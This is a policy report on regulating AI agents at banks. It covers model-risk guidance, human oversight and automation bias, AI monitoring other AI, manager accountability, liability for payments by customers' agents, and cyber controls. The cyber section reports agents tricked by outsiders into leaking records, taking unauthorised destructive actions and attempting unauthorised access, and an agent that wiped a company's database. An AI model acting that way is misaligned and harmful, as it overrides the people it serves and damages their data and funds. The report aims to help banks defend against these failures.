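US guidance on models predates the current wave of AI. The OCC issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, it and the Federal Reserve published much broader guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The American Banker article traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how much their losses would coincide under stress. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

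Before regulators excluded any AI from their guidance, they asked financial institutions in March 2021 how they used AI, how they controlled it and whether they needed clearer rules, ABA Banking Journal (2021) reported. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House science office in October 2025 that the old guidance, SR 11-7, was still an effective foundation, even for banks adopting AI, although it wanted clarification.

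On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance keeps the main parts of validation but applies more narrowly. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

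In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI and agents because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls on anything the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell takes this to mean that banks must manage excluded tools under the general expectations for everything they do. The disputes agent therefore still needs controls, but the agencies do not describe them.

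Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve gave another reason in a speech ten days later, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies might need a different approach. She expected banks' other risk management practices to support the adoption of agents in the meantime.

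The boundary may be hard to maintain once a bank connects an agent to a model. For example, an agent might read applicants' payslips and enter their income into a credit-scoring model. If the agent mistakes an annual bonus for monthly pay, even a properly validated model will return a wrong score. SR 26-2 covers the model and the quality of its inputs but not the agent that supplied them. American Banker reports that auditors are already tracing such chains from generative AI tools through credit models to the reserves banks hold against expected loan losses.

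The agencies may issue more guidance. In April they said they planned to issue a request for information (a formal call for comments) "in the near future" on banks' use of generative AI and agents. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and in August the software vendor CIMCON noted that it had no published timeline. By early December, the agencies did not appear to have issued it.

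The OCC has filled part of the gap with its November framework for examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", but the framework covers the same systems and is mainly relevant to the generative and agentic ones that SR 26-2 leaves out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may find some model risk principles useful for these systems. They may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of testing and validation to how fast a system changes, how much its outputs vary and how far it relies on models that suppliers keep updating.

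This is a sensible list of places where ordinary validation fails, but the framework only guides examiners at one agency, the OCC. Many banks will surely assess themselves against it, although the OCC does not expect them to, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports.

### Britain and Canada chose broader wording

Britain's guidance, SS1/23, comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The law firm TLT describes it as technology-neutral, although the PRA designed it to capture features that matter for AI. It therefore does not exclude agents as the US guidance does, and a bank has to decide whether a given agent counts as a model.

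That question does not arise for many British banks. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) limits SS1/23 to firms with approval to use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* reports that an April 2026 amendment added the models that these banks use in stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. The amendment did not extend SS1/23 to other banks. A lender without internal model approval could therefore give agents wide powers and still be outside SS1/23, although the PRA's other rules would apply.

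The PRA has tried to explain how its principles apply to newer systems. It discussed this with 21 firms in October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). Firms at a separate set of meetings supported its approach, and the summary in Bank of England (2026) singles out SS1/23. In a letter to the Chancellor, Breeden and Woods wrote that most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI but agreed that risk management must evolve as banks deploy more complex systems. The firms were probably somewhat polite because they were talking to their own supervisor, but banks have little reason to praise guidance that hinders them.

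Canada has gone furthest in bringing AI within its definition of a model. In September 2025, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canadian banks and insurers, released a new version of its model guidance, *Guideline E-23*. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 for every federally regulated financial institution. The law firm DWW explains that the old version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results".

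A disputes agent would probably fit that description. OSFI also warns in the guideline that self-learning models that make decisions autonomously may become common. When respondents complained that the definition was too broad, OSFI replied in *Guideline E-23* that the breadth was intentional and that institutions should match their controls to each model's risk rating.

| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
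|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 17 April 2026 | May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
| Institutions | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms with approval to use internal models for capital | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Agents | Outside its scope | No exclusion, but an agent must count as a model | Probably within its scope |

From May, an international bank that runs the same agent in Canada, the UK and the US may have to treat it as a model in Canada, decide whether it is one in the UK and manage it under general principles in the US. Applying the Canadian standard everywhere would be easiest, and the US exclusion would then have little effect on the largest banks. Despite the Canadian standard's broad wording, validators there will still have no fixed set of outputs to test and no guarantee that the supplier won't change the model.

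### Whether the exclusion was justified

The agencies' case for leaving agents out is strongest where validation depends on a stable system. If every agent had to pass full validation before use, banks would either give up on agents or write long reports on versions that suppliers had already replaced. American Banker argues that delay is also dangerous because criminals can attack a bank with AI without validating anything first. A bank may be less safe if it cannot use AI to defend itself until the system has passed tests meant for loan-loss models.

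Rapid change is a weaker reason for leaving out the steps other than testing before use. A bank can keep an inventory, name an owner, appoint an independent reviewer and monitor results even if a system changes every month, and it arguably needs these steps more for such a system than for a stable model. The agencies could have kept them for agents and relaxed only the testing before use. The OCC expects to update its November framework regularly, which suggests that an authority can write about agents before the technology settles.

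The opposing article in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it, even though examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents. For example, two banks might buy the same disputes agent. One runs 3,000 test cases and repeats them after every update, while the other runs 50 and relies on monitoring. Both could say that they followed their own governance practices, but neither would know in advance whether an examiner would agree. Some banks will respond by doing too little, and others by avoiding agents that would have served their customers well. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

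The loss to banks is limited, however, because a bank could depart from SR 26-2 without criticism even if it covered agents, and supervisors can act against unsafe practices either way. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Banks still lack an agreed description of good practice. A global bank can write its own or borrow from the FSB. A regional bank that buys an agent from a supplier has fewer experts to do this and may rely on the supplier's own test results.

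Excluding agents from the guidance was a reasonable stopgap in April, but it becomes harder to defend with each month the agencies go without issuing the request for information. The agencies would help banks most by saying how much retesting they expect when a supplier changes the model behind an agent, because a bank cannot estimate the cost of running an agent without knowing this.

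## Human approval, accountability and liability for what an agent does

Testing cannot cover everything an agent might do, so banks also rely on people to catch its mistakes. The number they catch depends on when they see an action and how long they have to examine it. When a mistake gets through, the law has to determine which manager is accountable for it and who bears the loss.

### Approving, watching or setting limits

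A bank can require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it, as the fraud analysts approve proposed detection rules. The agent then works no faster than its reviewers. The reviewers need to know the facts of each case. An employee who approves a refund should read the complaint and the payment record, because the agent's summary will repeat any errors the agent made in processing them.

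A bank can also let the agent act while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. That person needs less detail about each case but must know what normal activity looks like. Harm also has to build up slowly enough for someone to stop it, and even ordinary trading software can cause harm quickly. In 2012 a faulty system at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

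In the loosest arrangement, a person decides in advance what the agent may do and reviews its records afterwards. The agent can run at full speed, but the person has to foresee what could go wrong. The review can only limit the damage, for example by finding a mistaken refund while the bank can still recover it.

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called these arrangements "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command". It said human-in-command is meant for highly autonomous systems such as agents. It also listed two safeguards that a bank can add to any of the three. A kill switch stops the system or reduces what it can do, and contestability lets a customer appeal against a result, such as a refused loan.

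One agent can work under all three. An agent that handles disputes might look up transactions freely, pay small refunds within a daily limit while an employee watches the total, and ask for approval before paying a large one.

### The FSB's practice on human oversight

Under the FSB's tenth practice, institutions match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. In June the FSB defined meaningful oversight as giving people enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A bank can provide one of these without the others. For example, a junior employee may see that a refund is wrong but lack the authority to stop it, and a manager with that authority may be discouraged from intervening by a target for clearing cases quickly.

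The draft also said that staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped to design it, and should be trained for the stage of its life they are responsible for. When an outside company supplies the AI, the bank should check whether the product allows effective oversight. A reviewer has little to assess if an agent shows only its final answer.

In the FSB's examples for agents that move money, some institutions require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value. Others keep the agent out of the payment system, so a person has to make the payment. The FSB also described records of an agent's intermediate steps, including the tools and data it used, its reasoning at each decision and its criteria for success. If an agent closed a dispute because the customer had stopped replying, the record of those criteria might be the only sign that the case was unresolved.

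The approval triggers in the final version make an agent stop and ask a person. In June the FSB had also described triggers that change the form of oversight. A bank might start by requiring a person to approve every refund, switch to monitoring once reviewers overturn fewer than one in 200, and return to approval if the rate rises again. This is a sensible way to give an agent more freedom, but only if the reviewers were looking for mistakes.

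### Officials' doubts and the evidence on automation bias

Some officials involved doubt that human approval is much of a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May, three weeks before the FSB published its draft, that retaining overall accountability matters more. Someone accountable for a whole process has to ask whether the agent should have the job and whether its reviewers have enough time, questions that someone checking single outputs may never consider.

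The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records firms' view that the rise of agents challenges the idea of a human in the loop. The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for financial firms in the EU, has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work they hand to AI. An official there told Insurance Journal that its concerns extend to repetitive tasks in middle and back offices (*Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, 2026). Reviewers are probably most likely to stop paying attention during this kind of work.

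Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists did much worse than they would have without it.

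Incentives can reduce the bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people doing simulated flight tasks made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This finding supports the FSB's suggestion in June that banks reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. Neither experiment took place in a bank, and a reviewer who sees the same kind of refund for months may make more errors than a volunteer in a short study.

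The FSB's draft advised banks to look for reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals unchanged. This is a useful but ambiguous warning sign. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 98% of its proposals and a careless one 100%, a difference that is hard to detect over a few dozen cases. A bank could learn more by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

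### What an approval trigger catches and misses

A bank cannot practically escalate every action an agent takes to a human reviewer. To use invented figures, if an agent takes 10,000 actions a day for a bank's customers and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours a day. Escalating 20% would take 200 hours, or about 34 employees each reviewing for six hours. Escalating 2% would take 20 hours, which four employees could manage.

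If the bank escalated 20% but paid for only 20 hours of review, each review would get 36 seconds. The policy would look ten times stricter than escalating 2%, but reviewers would hardly have time to open the customer's file.

Suppose the bank requires the agent to ask for a person's approval when an action involves more than £500, when the bank could not reverse it, or when the agent has rarely handled that kind of case. On a typical day, actions meet these conditions 240 times in total, but 40 actions meet two of them, so people review 200 actions.

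| Condition | Actions a day | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than £500 | 80 | A £4,000 refund to the wrong customer | Ten £400 refunds to the same wrong customer |
| Not reversible | 90 | A payment to a fraudster's account at another bank | A wrong £15 fee on 600 accounts, which the bank can refund once it notices |
| Unfamiliar case | 70 | A mishandled first request from a dead customer's executor | A father and son with the same name and address, whom the agent takes for one person |

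The trigger catches single large mistakes better than small, familiar ones that the agent repeats. If the agent misreads a new fee rule and wrongly refunds £40 to 300 customers, the bank loses £12,000 without anyone reviewing a case. A limit on the total value of refunds with the same stated reason would catch this. A similar limit on refunds to one customer would catch repeated mistakes on the same account.

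The bank could also review a random 1% of the 9,800 actions that did not meet the trigger, which would add 98 reviews and about ten hours. If those 9,800 actions include 300 wrong refunds, the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 95%, but with 30 wrong refunds it is about 26%. Random checks are therefore good at finding a widespread fault within a day but poor at finding a rare one, and the reviewer still has to recognise the mistake.

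It also matters whether ordinary software or the agent itself decides when a case needs human approval. Software can check an amount or look up whether the bank can reverse a type of payment. Unfamiliarity is harder to define, so a bank may be tempted to leave that judgment to the agent, but an agent that has mistaken a father for his son will not flag the case as unfamiliar.

### Using AI to monitor AI

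As agents multiply, banks will struggle to find enough reviewers. One answer is to have AI do some of the monitoring. In its June draft, the FSB called this "AI-in-the-loop", where AI raises alerts and people respond to them. The FSB said that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or done by AI, while institutions and individuals remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft's advice on oversight as shaped by the limits of human review at scale.

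A monitor can direct scarce reviewers to the actions most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 100 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are wrong, and that a second AI system flags 90% of the wrong actions and 1% of the correct ones. Reviewers would then see 90 of the 100 mistakes, along with 99 correct actions. Reviewing them all would take about 19 hours, roughly the same as under the 2% trigger.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, which is doubtful if both run on the same foundation model. If 40 of the 100 mistakes come from a style of invoice that both systems misread, the monitor flags 90% of the other 60, which is 54, and misses 46 instead of 10, though its results on everything else would still look excellent.

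A bank can reduce this overlap by using a different supplier's model for the monitor or by giving the monitor different information, such as the original invoice without the agent's summary. Simple software is better than either model for enforcing hard limits, because it can apply them without reading the invoice and so can't misread it. For example, a program can block every payment above £500 that lacks an approval code.

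### The manager who answers for the agent

Someone has to be accountable for the whole process, and British law identifies that person. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, regulators approve the people who run the main parts of a bank, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. A bank cannot leave an important activity to a committee whose members all assume someone else is in charge.

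The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 sets out when a regulator can act against a senior manager under the "duty of responsibility". The bank must have broken a regulatory requirement, the manager must have been responsible for the activity concerned, and the manager must have failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The regulator has to prove all three, so a mistake by an agent is not enough on its own to make its manager liable.

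If the 300 wrong refunds at the invented bank also broke a rule on treating customers fairly, the head of operations would have a strong defence provided she had limited the agent's refunds, had it retested when the fee rule changed, received weekly figures on its errors and stopped it once errors rose. Her defence would be weak if she had approved the agent based on a supplier's presentation and never asked for figures. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers management information, data and ongoing monitoring essential for AI, as they were for older systems.

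The regulators have already applied this thinking to technology. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB adequately managed its main technology supplier. A manager who accepts a supplier's word that an AI agent is ready would be in a similar position.

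Addleshaw Goddard argues, however, that the regime does not fully address AI tools that make decisions by themselves, especially where a bank uses them to replace human decisions altogether. Part of the difficulty is that a senior manager must take reasonable steps to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee how that person does the job. An agent is not a person, and the FSB has dropped its own suggestion that banks treat agents as synthetic employees. A manager can ask a deputy to explain a decision, and the deputy has a career to lose. An agent can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe how the agent reached the decision.

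Harm that nobody foresaw is another problem. If an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way that no test revealed, the manager will say that nobody could have prevented it. Regulators can reply that she knew, as the industry now does, that agents do unexpected things, and should have restricted what this one could do. That reply is persuasive if the agent had broad powers over payments, but much weaker if it could only draft letters.

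A named manager can probably meet the duty if the agent has narrow permissions and good records, and its reviewers have time to do their job. She would probably struggle to show that she had met it for an agent with wide access and few records. Managers therefore have a personal reason to limit agents, which may be the regime's most useful effect. The regime also directs attention to the person who decided how many reviewers to hire, when a bank might prefer to blame the employee who approved a bad payment after 36 seconds.

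It remains unclear how much assurance regulators expect from senior managers. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked whether regulators were doing enough about AI in finance, and called on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of 2026 what assurance it expects. The committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Until a regulator gives worked examples or brings a case about an agent, managers will have to judge what is enough by what other banks do.

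Other jurisdictions tie responsibility less closely to individuals. The EU's DORA makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for managing ICT risk. American regulators can penalise individual bankers, but the US has no general equivalent of the British statements of responsibilities.

### When the customer's own agent makes a wrong payment

If a bank's own agent sends money that a customer never asked to send, the payment is unauthorised and the bank generally has to refund it. Cases are harder when customers use their own agents. Banks have detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

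Suppose a customer gives an agent her online banking password and asks it to pay a plumber $180, but the agent pays $1,800 and the plumber disappears. In the US, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. But a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave her password or other means of access to the person who made it, even if that person exceeded her instructions. She is liable for such transfers until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

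If this rule applies to agents, she bears the full $1,800 loss from her agent's mistake, though she might have lost only $50 if a thief had taken the money. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, describes Regulation E as transferring liability to customers who share their passwords.

Whether it does apply is less certain. Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank would probably argue that the customer gave her password to the company that runs the agent. That argument is plausible for a hosted service but less so for an agent running on her own computer. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*,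 which grew out of a symposium in late 2025, has a chapter on what existing law does and doesn't cover.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU directive they came from, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with her bank. Otherwise, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, though she may have to bear the first £35, or €50 in the EU. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed in her duties to protect her password, either intentionally or through gross negligence. The bank has to prove this, and a record that someone used the right password is not necessarily enough.

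A customer who gave her password to an agent could therefore lose if the bank argued that she had agreed to let the agent consent for her or, failing that, that she was grossly negligent in sharing the password. She would have a better case if the bank had offered agents an official way to connect and she had used it.

Security rules make some of these mistakes less likely in Britain and the EU. For most online payments, the bank must check the customer's identity in two independent ways and show her the amount and the recipient. The plumber's payment would appear on her phone as £1,800, and she could refuse it. In effect, the law requires a person to approve many payments, with exemptions for small amounts and trusted recipients. But a customer who approves a dozen of her agent's requests a day may stop reading them. Once she taps "approve", she would find it very hard to argue that she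 did not consent.

| What went wrong | US consumer law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the password | Customer's loss usually capped at $50 if she reports it promptly | Bank refunds, less up to £35, unless the customer was grossly negligent or worse |
| The customer's agent pays too much | Customer probably bears it if she gave the agent access; untested | Depends on whether she consented to that payment |
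| A fraudster tricks the agent into paying | Unsettled | Unsettled; banks must reimburse many victims of payment scams, but the rules assume that someone deceived the customer |

### Banks' new terms

Some American banks have responded by blocking or restricting outside agents. Citigroup does not let them log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still share read-only data through certain providers. JPMorgan Chase has also said it will block outside agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is restricting them while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and that it believes a person should approve money leaving an account.

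Banks also have a commercial motive. Albu notes that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit customers but cost the banks a cheap source of funding. The concern about liability is real, but the policy it justifies also protects banks' profits.

Wells Fargo tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that from 24 November it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. It also reserves the right to block such tools. Faisal (2026) reports in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* that the full agreement deems an agent's transactions authorised by the customer "without further verification" and makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents. Colliander (2026) writes in *Bankerna* that several other large American banks have tightened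 their terms while building their own AI assistants.

Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), the version in force from May, already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed to use their accounts, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". The bank's new terms extend this responsibility from a chosen relative or bookkeeper to software. Treating the two alike is a bit unfair to customers, who usually know their bookkeeper's habits but have little means of testing an agent.

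A contract alone can't settle who is liable, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away their rights. If Regulation E already makes customers liable for what an agent does with their password, the new terms mostly repeat the law. If it does not, any terms that make customers liable for more than the regulation allows are unenforceable, although many customers who read them will never ask for a refund. Regulation E covers only consumers, so a small company whose agent overpays has to rely largely on its contract with the bank.

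In June Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, said that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows, according to Pizzolato (2026), in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that American regulators are now looking more closely at whether banks' liability policies for agents unfairly try to hold customers responsible. Banks can keep their current terms unless regulators rule against them.

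Better evidence of what customers authorised would resolve some disputes, whatever regulators decide. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). If the customer had signed a digital instruction such as "pay this plumber up to $180 by Friday", the bank could compare it with the payment and refuse a $1,800 charge. Google proposed signed records of this kind in its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025.

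Such a record would also show when the agent was at fault, but payment law has few rules for the company that made it. In Britain and the EU, a licensed payment initiation service, which starts payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request, must compensate the bank for unauthorised payments it is responsible for. An AI company whose agent logs in with the customer's password may fall outside that rule. The customer and the bank would then have to settle which of them bears the loss, even though the agent's maker was best placed to prevent it.

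## Cyber risk from and to AI agents

An agent may make a wrong payment because of its own error or because a criminal has manipulated it. Criminals can also use their own agents against a bank. Officials tend to discuss all three as cyber risk, but the bank needs different controls for each.

### Attack, manipulation and overreach

A bank cannot control a criminal's AI agent, so it has to protect its own systems. It fixes known flaws in its software, checks identities in more than one way, divides its network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and watches for unusual payments. Banks did all this before AI agents existed, but they may now have to do it faster.

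Outsiders can also manipulate the bank's own agent. An agent reads emails, complaints and web pages written by strangers, and may treat something in them as an instruction from the bank. *Pandora's Bots*, by the law firm Akerman, describes a two-week study in which researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities gave agents real tools in a realistic environment. The researchers got the agents to disclose financial records, take destructive actions without authorisation and obey strangers who posed as authorised users. The study did not take place in a bank, but an agent that handles disputes at a bank would also receive messages from strangers.

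An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. ITPro reports that an agent wiped a startup's database in nine seconds. The startup's cloud provider, Railway, did not require confirmation for the deletion and kept the backups in the same place as the data. Railway recovered the data and now holds deleted data for 48 hours so that customers can undo a deletion.

| Risk | Main existing controls | Where they fall short |
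|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack the bank with agents | Fixing flaws, identity checks, divided networks, fraud detection | Staff may fix flaws more slowly than attackers find them |
| Outsiders manipulate the bank's agent | Limits on access, hostile testing, approval triggers | Testers cannot try every misleading message |
| The agent exceeds its authority without an attacker | Limits on access, approval triggers, logs, a way to stop it | The bank may not have foreseen the action it needed to forbid |

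Limiting an agent's access helps with both manipulation and overreach. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whether a criminal told it to or it misread its goal. These limits do much less against a criminal's own agent, whose access depends on what the criminal can steal or break into.

### The G7 statement of September 2025

In a short statement, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) said that AI could strengthen banks' defences, for example by spotting unusual network activity or deciding which software flaws to fix first. It also said that AI could let criminals work with more precision, speed and scale, and that AI systems could themselves become targets. Weak human oversight might delay the discovery of an incident, and institutions without AI expertise might be especially vulnerable.

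The group said that the growing complexity and autonomy of AI, "particularly generative and agentic AI", introduced new cyber risks. It encouraged countries to monitor both kinds of AI and warned that they could help criminals write convincing personal messages. It said little else about agents specifically and did not discuss which actions a bank should let an agent take.

The group suggested seven questions for financial institutions to consider. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical agent that pays refunds.

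| Subject | The group's question, in brief | Applied to a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Do governance arrangements respond to new AI risks? | Has anyone reviewed its powers since it gained a new tool? |
| Cyber security | Do AI systems follow secure-by-design principles? | Did developers limit its access before launch? |
| Data | Does the institution vet its data sources and track where data came from? | Can the agent's software separate bank records from text that a customer sent? |
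| Logging | Does the institution log and review anomalies? | Would anyone notice if it opened 500 files to settle one dispute? |
| Identity | Can systems withstand impersonation and AI-enabled fraud? | Does anything check who is asking for the refund? |
| Incident response | Do plans cover AI-enhanced attacks and AI-specific incidents? | Do the staff on duty at night know how to stop it? |
| Skills | How will the institution get enough expertise to evaluate and monitor AI? | Does anyone at the bank understand it, or only the supplier? |

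The group asked about criminals who impersonate people, but not about an agent's own identity in the bank's systems, which matters just as much.

The group suggested that authorities build their own understanding of AI-specific cyber risks, encourage firms' leaders to take an interest, talk to technology companies and academics, and add AI to existing risk processes. It said that the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". A bank could therefore ignore all seven questions without breaching any rule, although a supervisor could ask the same questions under its own powers.

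The group does not appear to have issued another statement on AI. In January 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a plan for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, with the same disclaimer. When the group ran a cross-border exercise in July, the Bank of Canada (2026) listed some of the group's recent publications, and only the 2025 statement was about AI. The G7's leaders went further in June. They called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about frontier models and said they would ask finance ministers and central bank governors to examine AI's risks and opportunities, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026).

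### Limiting what an agent can reach

Banks already give employees separate logins, restrict what each login can open and record its use. Agents need similar controls. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) described institutions that assign each agent its own identifier. If five agents share a login and one sends a strange payment, staff cannot tell which one sent it and have to block all five to be safe. Letting an agent use an employee's login is worse, because the records will show that the employee made the payment.

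Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. Suppose a bank with two million customers has an agent that handles 400 disputes a day. If the agent can open any customer's file, an attacker who controls it for a day could expose all two million. If the agent can open only the file of the customer whose case it is handling, and loses access when the case closes, the attacker could reach about 400. The FSB also applied the principle to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent uses for parts of its task. Otherwise, an agent with narrow access could pass a job to a sub-agent with wider access.

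If such limits often keep an agent from files it needs, the agent will hand many cases back to people, and a manager under pressure may respond by giving it access to everything. The FSB described one alternative, in which software grants and withdraws access in real time according to context. This reduces the number of permanent permissions, but the bank then depends on that software to assess the context correctly.

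Narrow permissions can combine to give an agent broad power. If an agent may mark accounts as dormant and close dormant accounts, it can in effect close any account. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper that sets no policy, distinguishes between controlling the actions an agent may take and controlling the outcome. In the dormant-account example, a bank can split the two powers between an agent and a person, as it would between two employees.

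Logs let the bank reconstruct what happened, and the FSB suggested searching them for signs that an agent is opening more customer records than its task requires. If the hypothetical disputes agent takes 50 steps per case, it produces 20,000 log entries a day, so software has to do most of the searching. The bank also needs to store the logs where the agent cannot alter them.

The bank must also be able to stop the agent, and a person may be too slow. Suppose an attacker makes an agent send ten £300 payments a minute. If an alarm sounds after three minutes and an employee takes another 12 to investigate and shut the agent down, the agent will have sent 150 payments worth £45,000. If the agent normally makes two or three payments in ten minutes, a program could pause it automatically after 20 payments and limit the loss to £6,000. The program would sometimes pause an agent that was only busy,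 but this does little harm unless customers urgently need the service.

According to DIGIT, the final version of the FSB's report describes a life insurer whose testers could manipulate its agents into attempting unauthorised access. Such agents will not reliably follow limits that exist only in their instructions, so these controls should sit outside the agent. The case is good evidence for hostile testing before launch, although one insurer's tests cannot show how often agents in general behave this way.

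Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also said at the end of November that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and it gave examples of good and poor practice (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

### The FSB's practice on cyber security

The 11th of the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices covers cyber security. As drafted in June, the practice is for institutions to manage cyber and ICT risks from AI and, where appropriate, to include AI in their tests and exercises, share information and use AI tools for defence. DIGIT's summary of the final version also mentions testing, information-sharing and security controls.

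Regulators rely heavily on existing rules. In June, the Financial Stability Board listed familiar measures, such as keeping unnecessary systems off the internet and isolating the most valuable ones, and said they could help even against advanced AI models. It recommended several layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose everything. Having several layers matters more with advanced AI, which can sometimes defeat a particular layer, such as intrusion-detection software.

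Some advanced AI models find software flaws faster and in greater numbers than before, so the FSB advised institutions to assess whether they can install fixes quickly enough. If no fix is ready, a bank can temporarily block attempts to exploit the flaw while it tests a permanent fix.

On tests and exercises, the FSB cited a British group of authorities and firms that maintains a library of severe but plausible scenarios. In 2026 the group added scenarios about AI, including one in which a criminal uses agents to get past a firm's internal controls and commit large-scale fraud. A bank can work through such a scenario to find out, for instance, whether its fraud and technology teams would each assume the other was dealing with the incident. The FSB was more cautious about using AI in threat-led penetration tests, which are realistic mock attacks based on intelligence about actual criminals.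 It said the ethical, legal and practical questions needed more work.

The FSB also encouraged institutions to share information about near misses as well as incidents. This is especially useful because a bank that finds its agent vulnerable in testing can warn others that bought the same product. But sharing is voluntary, and a bank may be reluctant to tell competitors about an embarrassing failure.

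### How the official view changed in 2026

In September 2025 the G7 group wrote mostly about what AI might do, but by the following summer officials were describing what models could already do. In May, Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA said in a joint statement on frontier models that current models can perform certain cyber tasks at high speed and scale, according to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*. The FSB wrote in its June draft that some advanced models can find and exploit flaws by themselves.

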